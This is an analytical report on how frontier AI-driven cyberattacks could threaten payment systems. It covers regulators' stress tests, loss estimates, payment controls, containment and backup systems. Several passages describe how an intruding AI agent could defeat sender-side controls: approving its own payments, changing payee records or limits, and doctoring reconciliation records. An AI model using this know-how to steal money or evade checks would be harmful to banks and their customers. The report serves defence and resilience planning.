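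The test also led the committee to loosen its time limit. In March 2023 it accepted that rushing to meet the limit could sometimes do more harm than missing it, for example if a bank resumed payments from records that were still wrong. It also accepted that some firms cannot recover until a supplier or a shared system has recovered.

Breeden and Mackinnon do not say how many firms would have met the deadline, so their findings are more useful as advice than as a measure of resilience. The scenario was also mild in ways that matter for AI intrusions. It involved only two firms, and the exercise began after they had found the problem, so it could not show how long an intruder might have gone unnoticed.

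The next test, in 2024, covered wholesale payments, which are large payments between financial firms. Financial Institutions News' *BoE sets out thematic findings from 2024 Cyber Stress Test* describes three versions: a suspected attack on the settlement of transactions, a confirmed attack and a longer one. A suspected attack can be harder to deal with than a confirmed one because other firms have to decide whether to disconnect from the victim, and if the suspicion is wrong, disconnecting causes a needless outage. A main finding of the Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* is that firms need to understand what disconnection involves, so that they can keep the connections that are safe enough.

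The participants modelled scenarios and responded to them well, but three years after the committee set its limit, they did not fully understand it or how a disruption could turn into a financial crisis. *Thematic findings from the 2024 cyber stress test* (Regulation Tomorrow, 2025) also reports that customers may be unable to switch to a different provider of wholesale payments during an outage, because these services are complex and often built for one client. The failure of a large provider is therefore more dangerous than that of a shop's card terminal, where customers can pay with cash instead.

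### The European Central Bank's test of 109 banks

The ECB ran its first cyber stress test between January and July 2024, with 109 of the large banks it supervises. In the scenario, every preventive measure had failed and an attack had badly damaged the databases of each bank's core systems.

All the banks filled in a questionnaire and sent documents. The ECB also required 28 of them to carry out a real recovery test and prove that it had worked, and supervisors visited those banks. These tests are better evidence than a paper exercise because a backup can look fine in a plan and still fail when staff try to use it.

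The ECB (2024) concluded that the banks had response and recovery plans but still had areas to improve. Reuters' *ECB's cyber security test shows 'room for improvement' for banks* (2024) puts keeping the business running after a hack first among these. The ECB gave each bank individual feedback and used the results in its yearly assessment of the bank's risks, but not to set the extra capital it recommends after ordinary stress tests.

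Its announcement does not include recovery times for the 28 tests, so outsiders cannot tell whether a typical bank would take an afternoon or a week to recover. The tests also assessed each bank's own ability to restore its systems. If many banks lost their databases on the same day, some would have to wait for the same supplier's engineers, and recovery could take much longer than in any single test.

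### A call for harsher scenarios

On 31 August 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which monitors cross-border financial risks for the G20, published a letter from its chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors. Bailey asked financial firms and their technology suppliers to prepare for "more severe scenarios" in which several firms, or the technology they share, fail together (Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*). Firms should also be able to rebuild critical systems from scratch, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*.

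Martin reports that the letter calls AI-related cyber risk the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system. That may overstate Bailey's view. The FSB's official summary (2026) begins with the danger of a disorderly fall in markets and says that frontier AI has complicated matters further. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026), from a committee that Bailey chairs, makes the narrower claim that cyber risk is the most immediate concern arising from frontier AI.

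Some large financial institutions are less worried and think their existing risk management can handle frontier models. British government research also found a catastrophic cyberattack on the financial system unlikely, according to The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion*, though that research predates the models of 2026. These doubts do not contradict Bailey's advice, since even an unlikely event can be worth rehearsing. A better objection to harsher tests might be that they take time from the specialists who have to repair software flaws.

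In April 2026, the Bank of England launched a test based on the failure of a cloud provider, and in October a British industry group simulated a similar disruption. The Bank then announced that its 2027 test would include frontier AI, and it scheduled an exercise for December 2026 in which authorities would practise dealing with several AI-related incidents at once (Business Quarter, *Bank plans frontier AI stress test*, 2026). Also in October, G7 finance ministers approved discussion-based drills on AI cyberattacks (Sellers, *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*, 2026).

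In a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 88 per cent of the British firms that responded expected the cyber skills of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years. But the Bank's tests are slow compared with the technology. The Bank published its 2022 findings in March 2023 and its 2024 findings in July 2025, and it expects to publish those of the 2026 test in summer 2027. At that pace, the findings of the first test with frontier AI would come out in 2028, when the threat would already have changed.

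### Three scenarios without probabilities

The ESRB published three hypothetical scenarios in July 2026. It assigned them no probabilities and meant them to help people discuss the risks, not to predict events.

In the mildest scenario, criminals use AI to steal from smaller banks, other financial firms and cryptocurrency companies. Most banks lose little, and only one fails badly enough that the authorities have to step in, but some cryptocurrency firms go bankrupt. Customers of small banks then move their money to large ones. Rating agencies downgrade the small banks, which raises their borrowing costs and drives away more money.

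In the second scenario, which is about espionage, foreign intelligence services get into most large EU banks and financial authorities within three months and stay there unnoticed. Payments continue as normal while foreign competitors use the stolen information to win business from EU banks, which lose market share over several years. The ESRB expects a loss of confidentiality and trust, but no immediate disruption. Elsewhere in the note, it warns that attackers with established access to critical systems could also use it for coordinated disruption.

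Only the third scenario is systemic. In it, a state attacks payment, clearing and settlement systems at the same time and spreads false information to frighten the public. The state also leaks its AI model so that criminals and activists can join in. The backup arrangements are not enough, and the financial system suffers severe short-term and long-term damage.

The decisive step in this scenario is the failure of the backups, which the ESRB assumes rather than calculates. The ESRB also does not specify how many hours the systems are down or how many payments fail. The scenario therefore describes how a disaster could unfold but is not evidence that one would.

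The autumn thefts from small Indian lenders look like the start of the first scenario, although nobody has shown that depositors left. The second scenario assumes that only a few states will have the strongest models. The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November made that less plausible, though states may still have access to better models.

In July, the Bank of England also described three possible futures and was more explicit about what would lead to each. The outcome depends on how much the models improve, how soon attackers get them and how quickly firms speed up their repair of flaws. If all three go well, firms mainly face constant repair work and the occasional outage it causes. In a middle case, large firms cope, but smaller shared suppliers, or energy and telecoms companies, fail and bring down several financial firms. If all three go badly, unrepaired flaws pile up and a system-wide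 event becomes more likely.

By December 2026 the first two conditions were unfavorable, because models had kept improving and attackers could download strong ones. Much less is known about the third, because banks do not publish how quickly they repair their systems.

### The $3.5 trillion estimate

In October 2023, the London insurance market Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies estimated that a cyberattack that disabled a major payment system would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion in lost output over five years. That is roughly 3 per cent of annual world output. Of that total, the United States would lose $1.1 trillion, China $470 billion and Japan $200 billion.

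The $3.5 trillion is an average of three levels of severity, weighted by how likely each is. Lloyd's (2023) gives the probabilities and the lowest and highest losses, and the middle loss follows from the average:

| Severity | Probability | World output lost over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 3.32% | $2.2 trillion |
| Severe | 0.50% | About $9 trillion (implied) |
| Extreme | 0.12% | $16 trillion |
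| Any of the three | 3.94% | $3.5 trillion on average |

Most of the probability is in the first row, so if such an attack did happen, the likeliest loss in the model would be $2.2 trillion. Multiplying the average loss by the total probability gives what Lloyd's calls the expected loss:

0.0394 × $3.5 trillion ≈ $140 billion

The period these probabilities cover is unclear. Lloyd's describes 3.32 per cent as the chance of a major attack within five years, which means about one such attack every 150 years. But it also calls this a "1 in 30-year" event, which normally means a chance of about 3.3 per cent in each year, or about 16 per cent in five years. The expected loss is $28 billion a year on the first reading and $140 billion a year on the second.

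The estimate covers 107 countries. It includes the costs to the organisations attacked, the disruption to businesses that cannot pay or be paid, lower productivity and a fall in consumer confidence. Countries with more online shopping and larger financial sectors lose more. The worst damage comes in the first year, and the world economy recovers fully by the third. Lloyd's *Counting the economic cost* says the researchers based the severity and probabilities on past events and a review of publications, and acknowledges that there are few precedents.

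No outage of a central system since 2021 has lasted more than about ten hours, so these outages cannot confirm or refute a loss of trillions. An attack would have to last far longer or spread far wider than anything seen so far to cost that much.

Lloyd's also has a commercial interest in the subject, since more than a fifth of the world's cyber-insurance premiums go through its market. It used the announcement to promote insurance. This does not make the estimate wrong, but Lloyd's states that the scenario neither replaces nor informs the ones its insurers have to run, so its own business does not depend on the figure being right.

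The probabilities could be too low, even if the loss estimates are too high. Lloyd's considers a systemic attack difficult because most payment firms run their own software and may have few dependencies in common, but the ESRB and the Bank of England see shared dependencies as one of the main dangers. The attacks on India's C-Edge and on the American supplier to Fedwire banks mostly support the ESRB and the Bank. However, the banks affected in each case handled less than 1 per cent of payments, so Lloyd's may still be right about the largest firms. The probabilities also predate AI that can carry out long attacks by itself.

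### What autonomous intrusion would change

An estimate for AI-led attacks would need to change at least five inputs. The table shows the evidence for each input and a published estimate or test that uses that input.

| Input | How AI agents could change it | Evidence so far | Where it has been used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions hit together | More firms hit within days | 16 South Korean firms reported break-ins within about two weeks, but no outages | Eisenbach and colleagues: cutting off one supplier's clients leaves banks with 60% of assets impaired |
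| Time to detection | Less time to notice an intruder before the damage | CERT-In: "from days to a few hours", without a count of cases | Heijmans and van der Woerd: 10 to more than 30 minutes to notice that a bank has stopped paying, whatever the cause |
| Hours of outage | Longer, if the intruder returns or damages backups | No known AI-led outage of a payment system | Eisenbach and colleagues: one day and five days |
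| State of records | False entries at several firms at once | Altered or deleted records at some Indian firms, none known at a central bank | Breeden and Mackinnon: two firms with false payee details; ECB: damaged databases. Neither published a loss |
| Repeat attacks | Cheap to try old victims again | Attackers returned to Indian firms that had made only partial repairs | ESRB: a series of attacks on small firms, described without figures |

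The evidence is strongest on how many firms would be hit together and weakest on how long an outage would last. The length probably matters most. A hundred banks down for an hour can catch up the same afternoon, but a week-long outage at one very large bank could drain liquidity from the others.

Detection is also harder to model than the table suggests. The published times measure how long it takes to notice an outage, so they do not help to estimate how long an intruder could alter records or copy data unnoticed while payments run normally.

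### Why worst cases do not multiply

Multiplying the worst published figures for each input can overstate some effects and understate others, as the results of Eisenbach and colleagues show. Their one-day figure for impaired banks is 31 per cent of the sector's assets. Multiplying that by five days gives an impossible 155 per cent, whereas the figure from their model is almost 60 per cent. For the shortfall of money, five times the one-day figure of $122 billion is $610 billion, but the model's figure is $1 trillion, because banks that could absorb one bad day run out of reserves later in the week.

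The probabilities are also hard to combine. Suppose a serious intrusion has a 1 in 20 chance of taking down many banks, a 1 in 20 chance of causing an outage that lasts for days and a 1 in 20 chance of leaving central records false. If the three are independent, all of them will happen together in about 1 in 8,000 serious intrusions (20 × 20 × 20). If one capable attacker tends to cause all three, they could happen together in as many as 1 in 20. The second estimate is 400 times the first, and there have been too few serious intrusions to show which is closer to the truth.

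The published figures also measure different things, so adding them together or using one to scale up the other would give a number with no clear meaning. The $1 trillion shortfall is money that a central bank could lend and mostly get back, while the $3.5 trillion from Lloyd's is permanently lost output.

A small change in the probability of the rarest case can outweigh everything else in an estimate. If AI made Lloyd's extreme attack ten times as likely, its probability would rise only from 0.12 to 1.2 per cent, but the expected loss would more than double, from $140 billion to $313 billion. It would take centuries of records to tell which of those two probabilities was right.

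## Checks, limits and delays that stop false payments

A false payment has to get through several checks before it reaches the recipient's account. Many of them run on the sender's systems, so an AI agent that controls those systems may be able to pass the checks or turn them off. Limits that another institution enforces are harder to defeat, but they also block honest payments. A limit on each firm does not cap the total loss if thieves rob many firms on the same day.

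### Keeping intruders out of the sender's systems

Swift set up its Customer Security Programme in 2016, the year of the Bangladesh Bank theft. Swift's *Customer Security Programme* describes the programme as mandatory. The 2026 version contains 26 mandatory security controls and six advisory ones, according to the consultancy Deloitte. Among other things, institutions have to restrict internet access and protect login details.

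Every institution must declare between July and December how far it complies, and support the declaration with an independent assessment. Swift says the assessment is "not a full audit" and that a bank's own compliance, risk or internal audit team can carry it out. Swift calls compliance rates "solid" but gives no figure, so outsiders cannot tell how many institutions fall short. According to the consultancy Elevate Consult, the institutions a bank deals with can see its compliance status, which gives the bank a commercial reason to comply.

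In 2026 Swift began requiring banks to protect data that travels between their back office and their Swift connection, which it had previously only advised, according to Keyfactor's *SWIFT Customer Security Controls Framework*. This helps if an intruder alters an order on the way, but not if the order was already false when it left the back office, as in some of the Indian cases.

In May 2018 the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), a central bank committee that sets global standards for payment systems, published a broader strategy against fraud at "endpoints", the places where banks' own systems connect to a large-value payment system or messaging network. *Reducing the risk of wholesale payments fraud related to endpoint security* (2018) has seven elements, according to ABA Banking Journal: operators and banks should understand the risks, set security requirements,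 promote compliance with them, use tools to prevent and detect fraud, respond quickly, share information, and coordinate with each other and with regulators.

The strategy depends on operators and banks in each country to turn it into an action plan. The committee monitored its members' progress and in October 2019 published a toolkit with examples of good practice and a template for measuring progress.

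In *TCH Comments on CPMI Proposed Strategy to Address Wholesale Payment Fraud* (2017), The Clearing House, which owns CHIPS, disputed the draft strategy's claim that a break-in at one endpoint could undermine confidence in a whole payment system. The final strategy kept that concern. None of the known thefts became systemic, which supports The Clearing House's position, but the committee's concern is more plausible if AI agents can break in at many endpoints in the same week.

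### Approval by a second person

Many firms require one employee to enter a large payment and another to approve it. In principle this stops a false order of any size, unless the thief controls both employees' accounts. But if a firm must check 10,000 payments a day and each check takes a minute, it needs about 21 full-time approvers.

Firms let software send most routine payments. In November 2026, Indian banks advised their fintech partners to restrict this automatic processing, according to Business Standard's *Banks push fintechs to plug fraud risks amid surge in digital payments* (2026).

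An AI agent that controls both employees' computers could give both approvals itself. It may not need to if it can alter the records behind a payment or the settings that determine who approves it, as some attackers in India did, according to a November 2026 warning in CERT-In's *Advisories*. In some cases thieves changed the recipient's account details in a lender's loan system, according to Business Standard's *RBI asks lenders to tighten API security amid rising cyberattack risks* (2026). The employee who approves such a payment sees a real customer's loan and the right amount, but the money goes to the thief.

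CERT-In advised organisations to verify the records behind a payment and the authority for it, as well as the payment request. Checking each change to a recipient's bank details may take less work than checking every payment, because recipients change their details much less often than they get paid. If 20 of a firm's recipients change their details in a day, one employee can check all of the changes.

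### Confirmation through another channel

That employee has to check the new details outside the system that an intruder may have altered, for example by phoning the recipient at a number on a paper contract. Like a second approval, this check can stop a false payment of any size. It still works when an AI agent controls the sender's computers, as long as the check does not depend on them. A phone number from an altered customer record is useless, and the agent could answer an email itself.

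Calling a recipient to confirm a payment takes several minutes, and an honest recipient who doesn't pick up may have to wait until the next day for the money. Firms can therefore make these calls only for large payments, new recipients and changed details.

A quicker method is to ask the receiving bank whether the name and account number match. CERT-In and the home ministry's cybercrime centre advised firms to verify both, according to Free Press Journal's *I4C, CERT-In Warn Banks And Fintech Firms Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks*. India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), gave lenders similar advice on 16 November. The check takes seconds, but a false payment will pass if the intruder has changed both the name and the number.

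The RBI also wants banks to be more suspicious of their partners. A senior banker told Business Standard that institutions "should not assume everything is secure at the other end" just because an instruction arrives over an approved connection.

### Limits on value and number

A limit on the size of each payment does not limit the total unless there is also a limit on how many payments a firm can send:

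largest loss per minute = largest payment allowed × payments allowed per minute

If a firm can send 100 payments a minute of up to 10,000 each, an intruder can take up to 1 million a minute. Halving either limit halves the speed of the loss, but money keeps leaving until someone stops it or the account is empty. A daily limit on the total caps the loss for that day. The Indian authorities advised firms to set limits per payment and per day, restrict the number of requests, and watch for unusual speed.

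These limits work against an AI agent only if it cannot change them. An agent that controls the sender's systems could raise a limit stored there, so the bank that holds the account, or the payment system itself, has to enforce the limit. It also has to use a separate channel to check any request to raise the limit. A firm that normally sends 8 million a day and 30 million on payday would have to arrange the higher limit in advance.

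### Brazil's limit of 15,000 reais

After the thefts through C&M and Sinqia, Brazil's central bank limited transfers to 15,000 reais (about $2,770) from 5 September 2025 for payment firms without a central bank licence and for institutions that connect through a technology supplier. The limit covers Pix and TED, an older type of bank transfer. Banco Central do Brasil's *Informe STR 020/2025* (2025) adds that institutions cannot avoid the TED limit by switching to the backup internet connection.

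The central bank's governor, Gabriel Galípolo, justified the figure by pointing out that 99% of corporate transfers are smaller, as Ayres reported in *Brazil's central bank enhances security of the financial system*. The other 1% could still account for much of the value transferred. A business that has to pay a supplier 100,000 reais through an affected firm must split the payment into seven transfers or use another bank.

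Thieves can split payments too. Moving the 800 million reais that the C&M thieves may have taken would require more than 53,000 payments at the limit, and that many payments are easier to notice than a few huge ones. But the limit would have done little to stop the theft from the two Mumbai lenders, where the average payment was already just under $3,000.

The central bank meant the limit to last only until an institution and its supplier met new security requirements. It then doubled the suppliers' adjustment period from four months to eight and kept the limit in force until it had accredited each supplier, according to SB24Horas. In July 2026 the bank listed only three suppliers as compliant, so institutions that used others were presumably still under the limit ten months after it began.

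The central bank also told unlicensed firms to apply for a licence sooner. Those that joined Pix after June 2024 had to apply between 1 January and 1 May 2026, according to Banco Central do Brasil (2025).

Thefts continued in 2026, including the one from BTG Pactual. By July the central bank was considering whether to restrict Pix access for institutions with weak security, according to Bahia Notícias' *BC estuda limitar acesso ao Pix a instituições mais vulneráveis*. It is hard to tell how much the limit helped, because thieves may have turned to institutions it did not cover.

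### Holds and instant payments

A hold delays a payment so that someone has time to notice it is false. Suppose false payments totalling 1 million leave every minute and the victim notices after 90 minutes. Without a hold, the victim loses 90 million. If the receiving bank holds each payment for 60 minutes, only the payments from the first 30 minutes have been released by then, so the victim loses 30 million. If the victim notices within an hour, it loses nothing.

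A hold at the receiving bank works even if an AI agent controls the sender's systems. But the bank has to confirm the payment through a channel outside those systems, or the agent can ask the bank to release the money.

Instant payments are useful because the money arrives within seconds. A shopkeeper who has to wait an hour for a payment cannot safely hand over the goods until then. Holding only unusual payments inconveniences fewer people than delaying every payment, but even a small error rate affects many. India's instant payment system, UPI, processed 975 million payments on 7 November 2026, the day before Diwali. A check that wrongly held one in a thousand would have delayed 975,000 honest payments that day. Reviewing them at five minutes each would have taken staff more than 80,000 hours.

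Unusual payments are also hard to define. Businesses often send large sums quickly to accounts they have never paid before, as Business Standard points out, and thieves do the same. Holiday shopping makes false payments even harder to spot.

The RBI is considering delayed credit, in which the recipient gets the money later, according to Business Today's *A 'kill switch' for your bank account?* (2026). A separate draft would require banks to offer customers a "Stop Switch" and let them set their own limits from July 2027, according to Mithun MK's *RBI draft*. These measures are mainly for people tricked into paying fraudsters. A customer's stop switch would not help if an intruder sent false payments from the bank's own systems.

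Banks can also block the accounts that receive stolen money. Correio Braziliense (2025) reports that since October 2025, Brazilian institutions have had to use all information available to them to identify suspect accounts, whatever the type of payment, and tell the holder if they block one. Blocking these accounts does not depend on the sender's systems either, but it may miss newly opened accounts with no suspicious history.

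In Business Standard's *Razorpay payout disruption puts spotlight on payment security* (2026), an industry executive said stricter checks had already slowed some legitimate transfers in India. In the same month, merchants could not send payments through RazorpayX, a business banking platform. On 18 November, the platform's owner told them upgrades at its partner bank were taking longer than expected and that service would resume within seven days. It is unclear whether the upgrades were a response to the attacks.

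### Reconciliation and a million a minute

Reconciliation means comparing two records of the same payments, such as a firm's list of what it meant to send and the bank's list of what actually left. It limits the loss to what a thief can take before the next comparison and the time it takes to stop further payments:

loss = amount per minute × (minutes until the next check + minutes needed to stop payments)

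The loss can't exceed any total limit or the money available in the account. The table shows the largest loss if false payments of 1 million leave every minute and the account holds enough to cover them:

| Control | Payments continue for | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation at the end of an eight-hour day | 480 minutes | 480 million |
| Reconciliation every 15 minutes, with an immediate stop | 15 minutes | 15 million |
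| Reconciliation every 15 minutes, with 20 minutes to stop payments | 35 minutes | 35 million |
| Total limit of 10 million | 10 minutes | 10 million |

Checking every 15 minutes instead of once a day cuts the largest loss by 97 per cent, but slow decisions can more than double the remaining loss. NPCI's undated guidance, *Best Practices*, tells Indian banks to suspend a service immediately if they notice serious abnormalities, and asks for at least two levels of senior staff to review fraud alerts. If each level took 15 minutes and payments continued in the meantime, 30 million would be lost during the review alone. Stopping the payments automatically and reviewing them afterwards would be safer, although a false alarm would then interrupt honest payments.

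Honest customers hardly notice reconciliation itself. The firm pays for the software and staff time, and frequent checks produce more false alarms because some payments are still in transit when the firm compares the two lists.

Reconciliation works against an AI agent only if there is at least one record the agent cannot alter. If the agent has added the false payments to the firm's own list, that list will match the payments actually made. The firm then has to check the payments against something older or held elsewhere, such as signed contracts or a customer's own records. Swift offers its customers daily validation reports, which give a bank a separate record of the messages it has sent. These reports help a bank discover altered records, but a bank that relied on them alone could still suffer a full day of losses.

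### Fifty firms at once

The 10 million limit performs best in the table, but it protects only one firm. If thieves attack 50 firms and each has the same limit, they can take

50 × 10 million = 500 million

That is more than a single firm without a limit would lose in a full working day, and the thieves need only ten minutes to take it if the attacks run at the same time.

A shared supplier or the payment system could set a limit for all 50 firms together. With 50 million stolen each minute, a joint limit of 100 million would stop the theft after two minutes. But it would also stop every genuine payment from those firms until someone had separated them from the false ones, and an attacker who wanted an outage could trigger the limit.

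Limits on what accounts can receive might do less harm. If a new account could receive at most 10,000 a day, the thieves would need 50,000 accounts to collect 500 million in one day, no matter how many firms they robbed. The RBI is considering restrictions on incoming money. These would burden people with new accounts who have honest reasons to receive a large sum, such as someone who has just sold a car.

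### Recall after sending

Recall, or asking for the money back, does not limit the loss, because the thieves may already have moved the money out of reach. On Pix, victims recovered less than a tenth of the value they disputed in 2025.

Brazil's central bank has since changed the refund procedure to identify more of the accounts involved in a fraud, recover more money and make fraud more expensive, according to its slides. Part of the change took effect on 2 February 2026, according to the law firm Demarest. Victims can now start a refund request themselves. Recovery figures for 2026 will be needed to judge how well the new procedure works.

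Freezing stolen money that has moved through several accounts means freezing some accounts that belong to honest people. A trader who sold a phone to a thief, for example, may have the payment frozen after handing over the phone. Faster freezes recover more stolen money but leave less time to check for such cases.

Recalling payments can still work after an AI agent has taken over the sending bank's systems, because the receiving banks and the payment system keep their own records. But if the agent has deleted the sending bank's list of payments, as some attackers in India did, the bank must first work out which payments were false. It also needs a way to prove its identity to other banks without using the compromised systems.

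### Nights, weekends and holidays

Most of these controls need someone to approve a payment, answer a phone or order a stop. CERT-In has found that attackers increasingly choose weekends, holidays and other times when fewer staff are watching, according to IANS. Instant payments run at those times too. If the account held enough money and nobody compared the records between 6 p.m. on Friday and 8 a.m. on Monday, false payments of 1 million a minute could continue for 62 hours and reach 3.72 billion.

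A limit on total payments works even when no one is monitoring them, but the possible loss depends on how the limit resets. If a daily limit of 10 million resets at midnight, an intruder who starts on Friday evening can take 40 million by early Monday, 10 million on each of the four days. A limit that resets only after staff have checked the account would keep the loss to 10 million.

Brazil has had lower night limits for individuals since 2021, when kidnappers were forcing victims to send money through Pix. Máximo reported that transfers between individuals were limited to 1,000 reais between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m., and that customers could no longer raise their limits instantly. The delay matters as much as the limit, because without it a kidnapper could make the victim raise the limit on the spot. A bank could protect against AI agents in the same way by delaying any increase in a firm's limit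 until the next working day. Honest firms would then have to plan large weekend payments in advance, and a hospital or airline with an urgent bill would need an exception that staff could approve at night.

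## Keeping payments going and restoring trusted records

When an intruder gets past the checks on payments, the quickest way to limit the damage is often to switch something off. In October 2026, security agencies urged organisations to install updates at once or take their systems offline (Morina, 2026, *Central banks monitoring global cyber security threat*). That autumn, a possible cyberattack led the US Treasury's financial crime unit to take some services offline (Tronco, 2026, *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat*). But switching off a payment service causes an outage, which may be what the attacker wanted. Banks and operators therefore need to isolate an intruder without stopping everything, and to make urgent payments some other way until they trust their records again.

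### Keeping a breach small

A bank can divide its network into sections and allow only approved traffic between them. If it has 1,000 computers in ten equal sections, an intruder who takes over one section controls 100 computers and has to find a way into each of the other nine sections.

The bank cannot completely seal off the sections of its network, because a payment order must travel from the customer's app to the bank's ledger and on to the settlement system. Adrian and colleagues note that most attackers detected recently used no malicious software and moved along routes that the network allowed. Dividing a network therefore works only if employees and programs can reach only what they need and must prove their identity whenever they move between sections. These controls are expensive and hard to install in old systems.

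The evidence that network divisions work is indirect. Crisanto and colleagues list network division among the standard controls that could have dealt with many of the weaknesses in the Mexican agencies. In South Korea, the intruders reached support systems but not core networks. Good network division would have that effect, but nobody has shown that it was the reason.

### Containment without waiting for people

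In the fastest attacks that Adrian and colleagues cite, the intruder moved to a second machine within seconds and began copying data within minutes. A bank that needs 15 minutes to reach a manager by phone cannot stop such an attack manually, but security software can isolate a suspicious computer automatically.

The software will sometimes isolate healthy computers too. Suppose a bank has 200 important systems, and each day the software wrongly isolates one healthy system in a thousand. It would then isolate healthy systems about 73 times a year (200 × 365 ÷ 1,000). If the bank suffers one real intrusion a year, almost 99 per cent of the isolations would be of healthy systems.

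Whether automatic isolation is acceptable depends on what it interrupts. An employee who loses a laptop for an hour can borrow another, but a large bank that loses its settlement connection for an hour leaves others waiting for money. A bank can let software isolate laptops on its own but require a person to confirm before the software cuts the settlement connection. Someone with the authority to confirm must then be on duty at night, and the intruder has several more minutes to act while that person decides.

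Attackers can also set off the alarm on purpose. If 20 banks use the same security product with the same settings, AI agents could make them all disconnect themselves by imitating a break-in at each one, without getting into any payment system.

### Disconnecting a participant

A bank under attack can disconnect itself, but others may disconnect it first. In the euro area, the national central bank that keeps a participant's T2 account can suspend the participant without notice if it judges that the participant threatens the system's safety. In India, the operator of the retail payment systems cut off C-Edge. The American supplier that Kotidis and Schreft studied shut down its servers, so its clients had no choice.

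Disconnection protects other banks from false payments, but it can also deprive them of genuine ones. How short of money they end up depends on whether it works in one direction or both. Suppose bank A normally pays B 40 and C 60 each day, and receives 60 from B and 40 from C:

| What the operator stops | B, compared with a normal day | C, compared with a normal day | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
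| Only A's outgoing payments | −40 | −60 | −100 |
| Payments in both directions | +20 | −20 | 0 |

If the operator stops only the payments A sends, B and C keep paying A and get nothing back. If it stops payments in both directions, B and C keep the money they would have sent. C still needs 20, but B has 20 to spare and could lend it. But customers of B and C can then no longer pay anyone who banks with A, and they will owe that money when A comes back.

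The ECB's *Business continuity management* page describes two less drastic options for a bank that has lost its own connection but whose staff can still be trusted. The bank can enter payments by hand on T2's website, or its central bank can enter them on its behalf. Neither option is safe if the intruder has stolen the staff's login details, so the central bank needs another way to check who is asking. The ECB also plans changes to T2 that would help critical participants connect through a second network provider if their usual one fails.

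### What reconnection requires

After a bank restarts its computers, its counterparties still need to know how the intruder got in and that the route is closed, because attackers returned to some Indian firms after partial repairs. The bank has to replace any passwords and signing keys that the intruder could have copied. It also has to compare its list of payments with the operator's, because payments it never sent may have settled in its name.

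The victim loses business every hour it stays disconnected, so it is a poor judge of whether it is ready to reconnect. An outside security firm can check the evidence, and the operator can admit a few small payments before it restores the full connection. The time to reconnect varies greatly. C-Edge was back after a day, while Brazil's central bank kept Sinqia off Pix for 17 days.

A shared standard of proof would save time. If 200 counterparties each wanted a two-hour call with the victim's engineers, the engineers would spend 400 hours on calls instead of repairing the systems. In September 2026, CPMI, a committee of central banks, and IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, published a draft *Cyber resilience toolkit* (CPMI-IOSCO, 2026) that includes advice on disconnection and reconnection. The toolkit is voluntary, and operators do not yet have a final version because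 its cover note (CPMI-IOSCO, 2026) invited comments until 1 December.

### The euro area's emergency system

Central settlement systems break down often enough to need a substitute. In Central Banking's *Number of unplanned outages in RTGS systems doubles* (2026), 38 central banks reported an average of 2.2 unplanned outages in the past year, up from one the year before.

The euro area's substitute, ECONS II, settles urgent payments when T2 is down. The central banks of Germany, France, Italy and Spain, which call themselves the 4CB, run both systems. According to 4CB's *Enhanced Contingency Solution (ECONS II) User Detailed Functional Specifications* (2026), ECONS II settles payments one at a time in central bank money, can also process files from clearing houses and similar institutions, and can stay open for up to five business days.

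Every account in ECONS II starts at zero, so a bank with €5 billion in T2 cannot use that money there. It has to borrow from its central bank against collateral or bring in money from elsewhere. Starting at zero is inconvenient after an ordinary breakdown, but it is useful after an attack on records because false balances in T2 do not carry over to ECONS II.

The system is deliberately small. Banks enter payments by hand on a screen, and only central banks can connect their own software to it. According to Bundesbank (2024) slides for German participants, the national central bank has to approve payments based on how critical they are. Transfers to and from T2S, the securities platform, need a fax form.

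ECONS II is only partly independent of T2. Banks reach it through a separate copy of the gateway that leads to T2, but both systems take basic data, such as the list of participants and their accounts, from the same source. A mistake in that source disrupted T2 in January 2025, when data that staff had entered to prepare for adding the Danish krone blocked the change to a new business day (Writzl, 2025, *Operational matters*). Nobody has reported that the mistake would also have stopped ECONS II, but an intruder who altered the shared data might be able to disrupt both systems.

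The emergency channel's most important real use came during the outage of 27 February 2025. Crisis managers activated it at 11:30 a.m. for payments such as those involving foreign currencies and margin calls, the money traders must hand over when prices move against them. TimesLIVE reported that only a few dozen payments went through, a tiny fraction of T2's usual traffic. Their value has not been made public, but even a few dozen large payments can prevent a good deal of trouble. The ECB had already scheduled a live trial of the channel for 12 March, which was compulsory for critical participants.

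This was still better than October 2020, when T2's predecessor failed on a Friday and settlement restarted only at about 10:30 p.m. Afterwards, the ECB and the Bundesbank declined to explain why neither the second site nor the contingency modules had worked, according to Finextra's *TARGET2 experiences total system failure*.

The Bank of England chose a more independent backup in 2014. Swift ran it on different software at other sites, and it could work out each bank's balance from copies of the settlement messages. When CHAPS stopped for most of a day that October, the Bank did not switch to the backup. A backup that shares little with the main system is harder to disable through the same fault, but it tends to have fewer functions and be less familiar to staff, so they hesitate to use it.

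### Copies that an intruder cannot change

A backup on the same network as the original may be useless after an attack, because the intruder can alter or delete both. American financial firms set up the Sheltered Harbor scheme in 2015 to deal with this. Each night a participating bank, or its supplier, saves the bank's customer account data in a standard format and encrypts it. The copy then goes into a vault that is cut off from the bank's ordinary network and doesn't allow stored data to be changed.

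If the bank cannot restore its own systems, staff can load the copy onto another platform they prepared in advance, so that customers can see their balances and access their money. The standard format ensures that the other platform can read the data. The scheme also aims to prevent runs, since customers have less reason to panic if they know that a record of their savings has survived. No bank is publicly known to have needed the scheme, so the evidence that it works comes from exercises.

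A protected copy is only as good as the data that went into it. Suppose a bank discovers on Wednesday afternoon that an intruder altered some balances the previous Friday. Tuesday night's copy is intact, but it contains the false balances. The bank has to go back to Thursday night's copy and work out for each account:

correct balance = last trusted balance + money received since then − money paid since then

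A customer who had $1,000 on Thursday, then received $300 and paid out $450, should have $850, whatever the altered ledger shows. The bank can recalculate that balance only if it has a trustworthy list of the payments as well as the Thursday balance. It can get many of the payments from the payment systems it uses, but transfers between two of its own customers may appear only in its own records.

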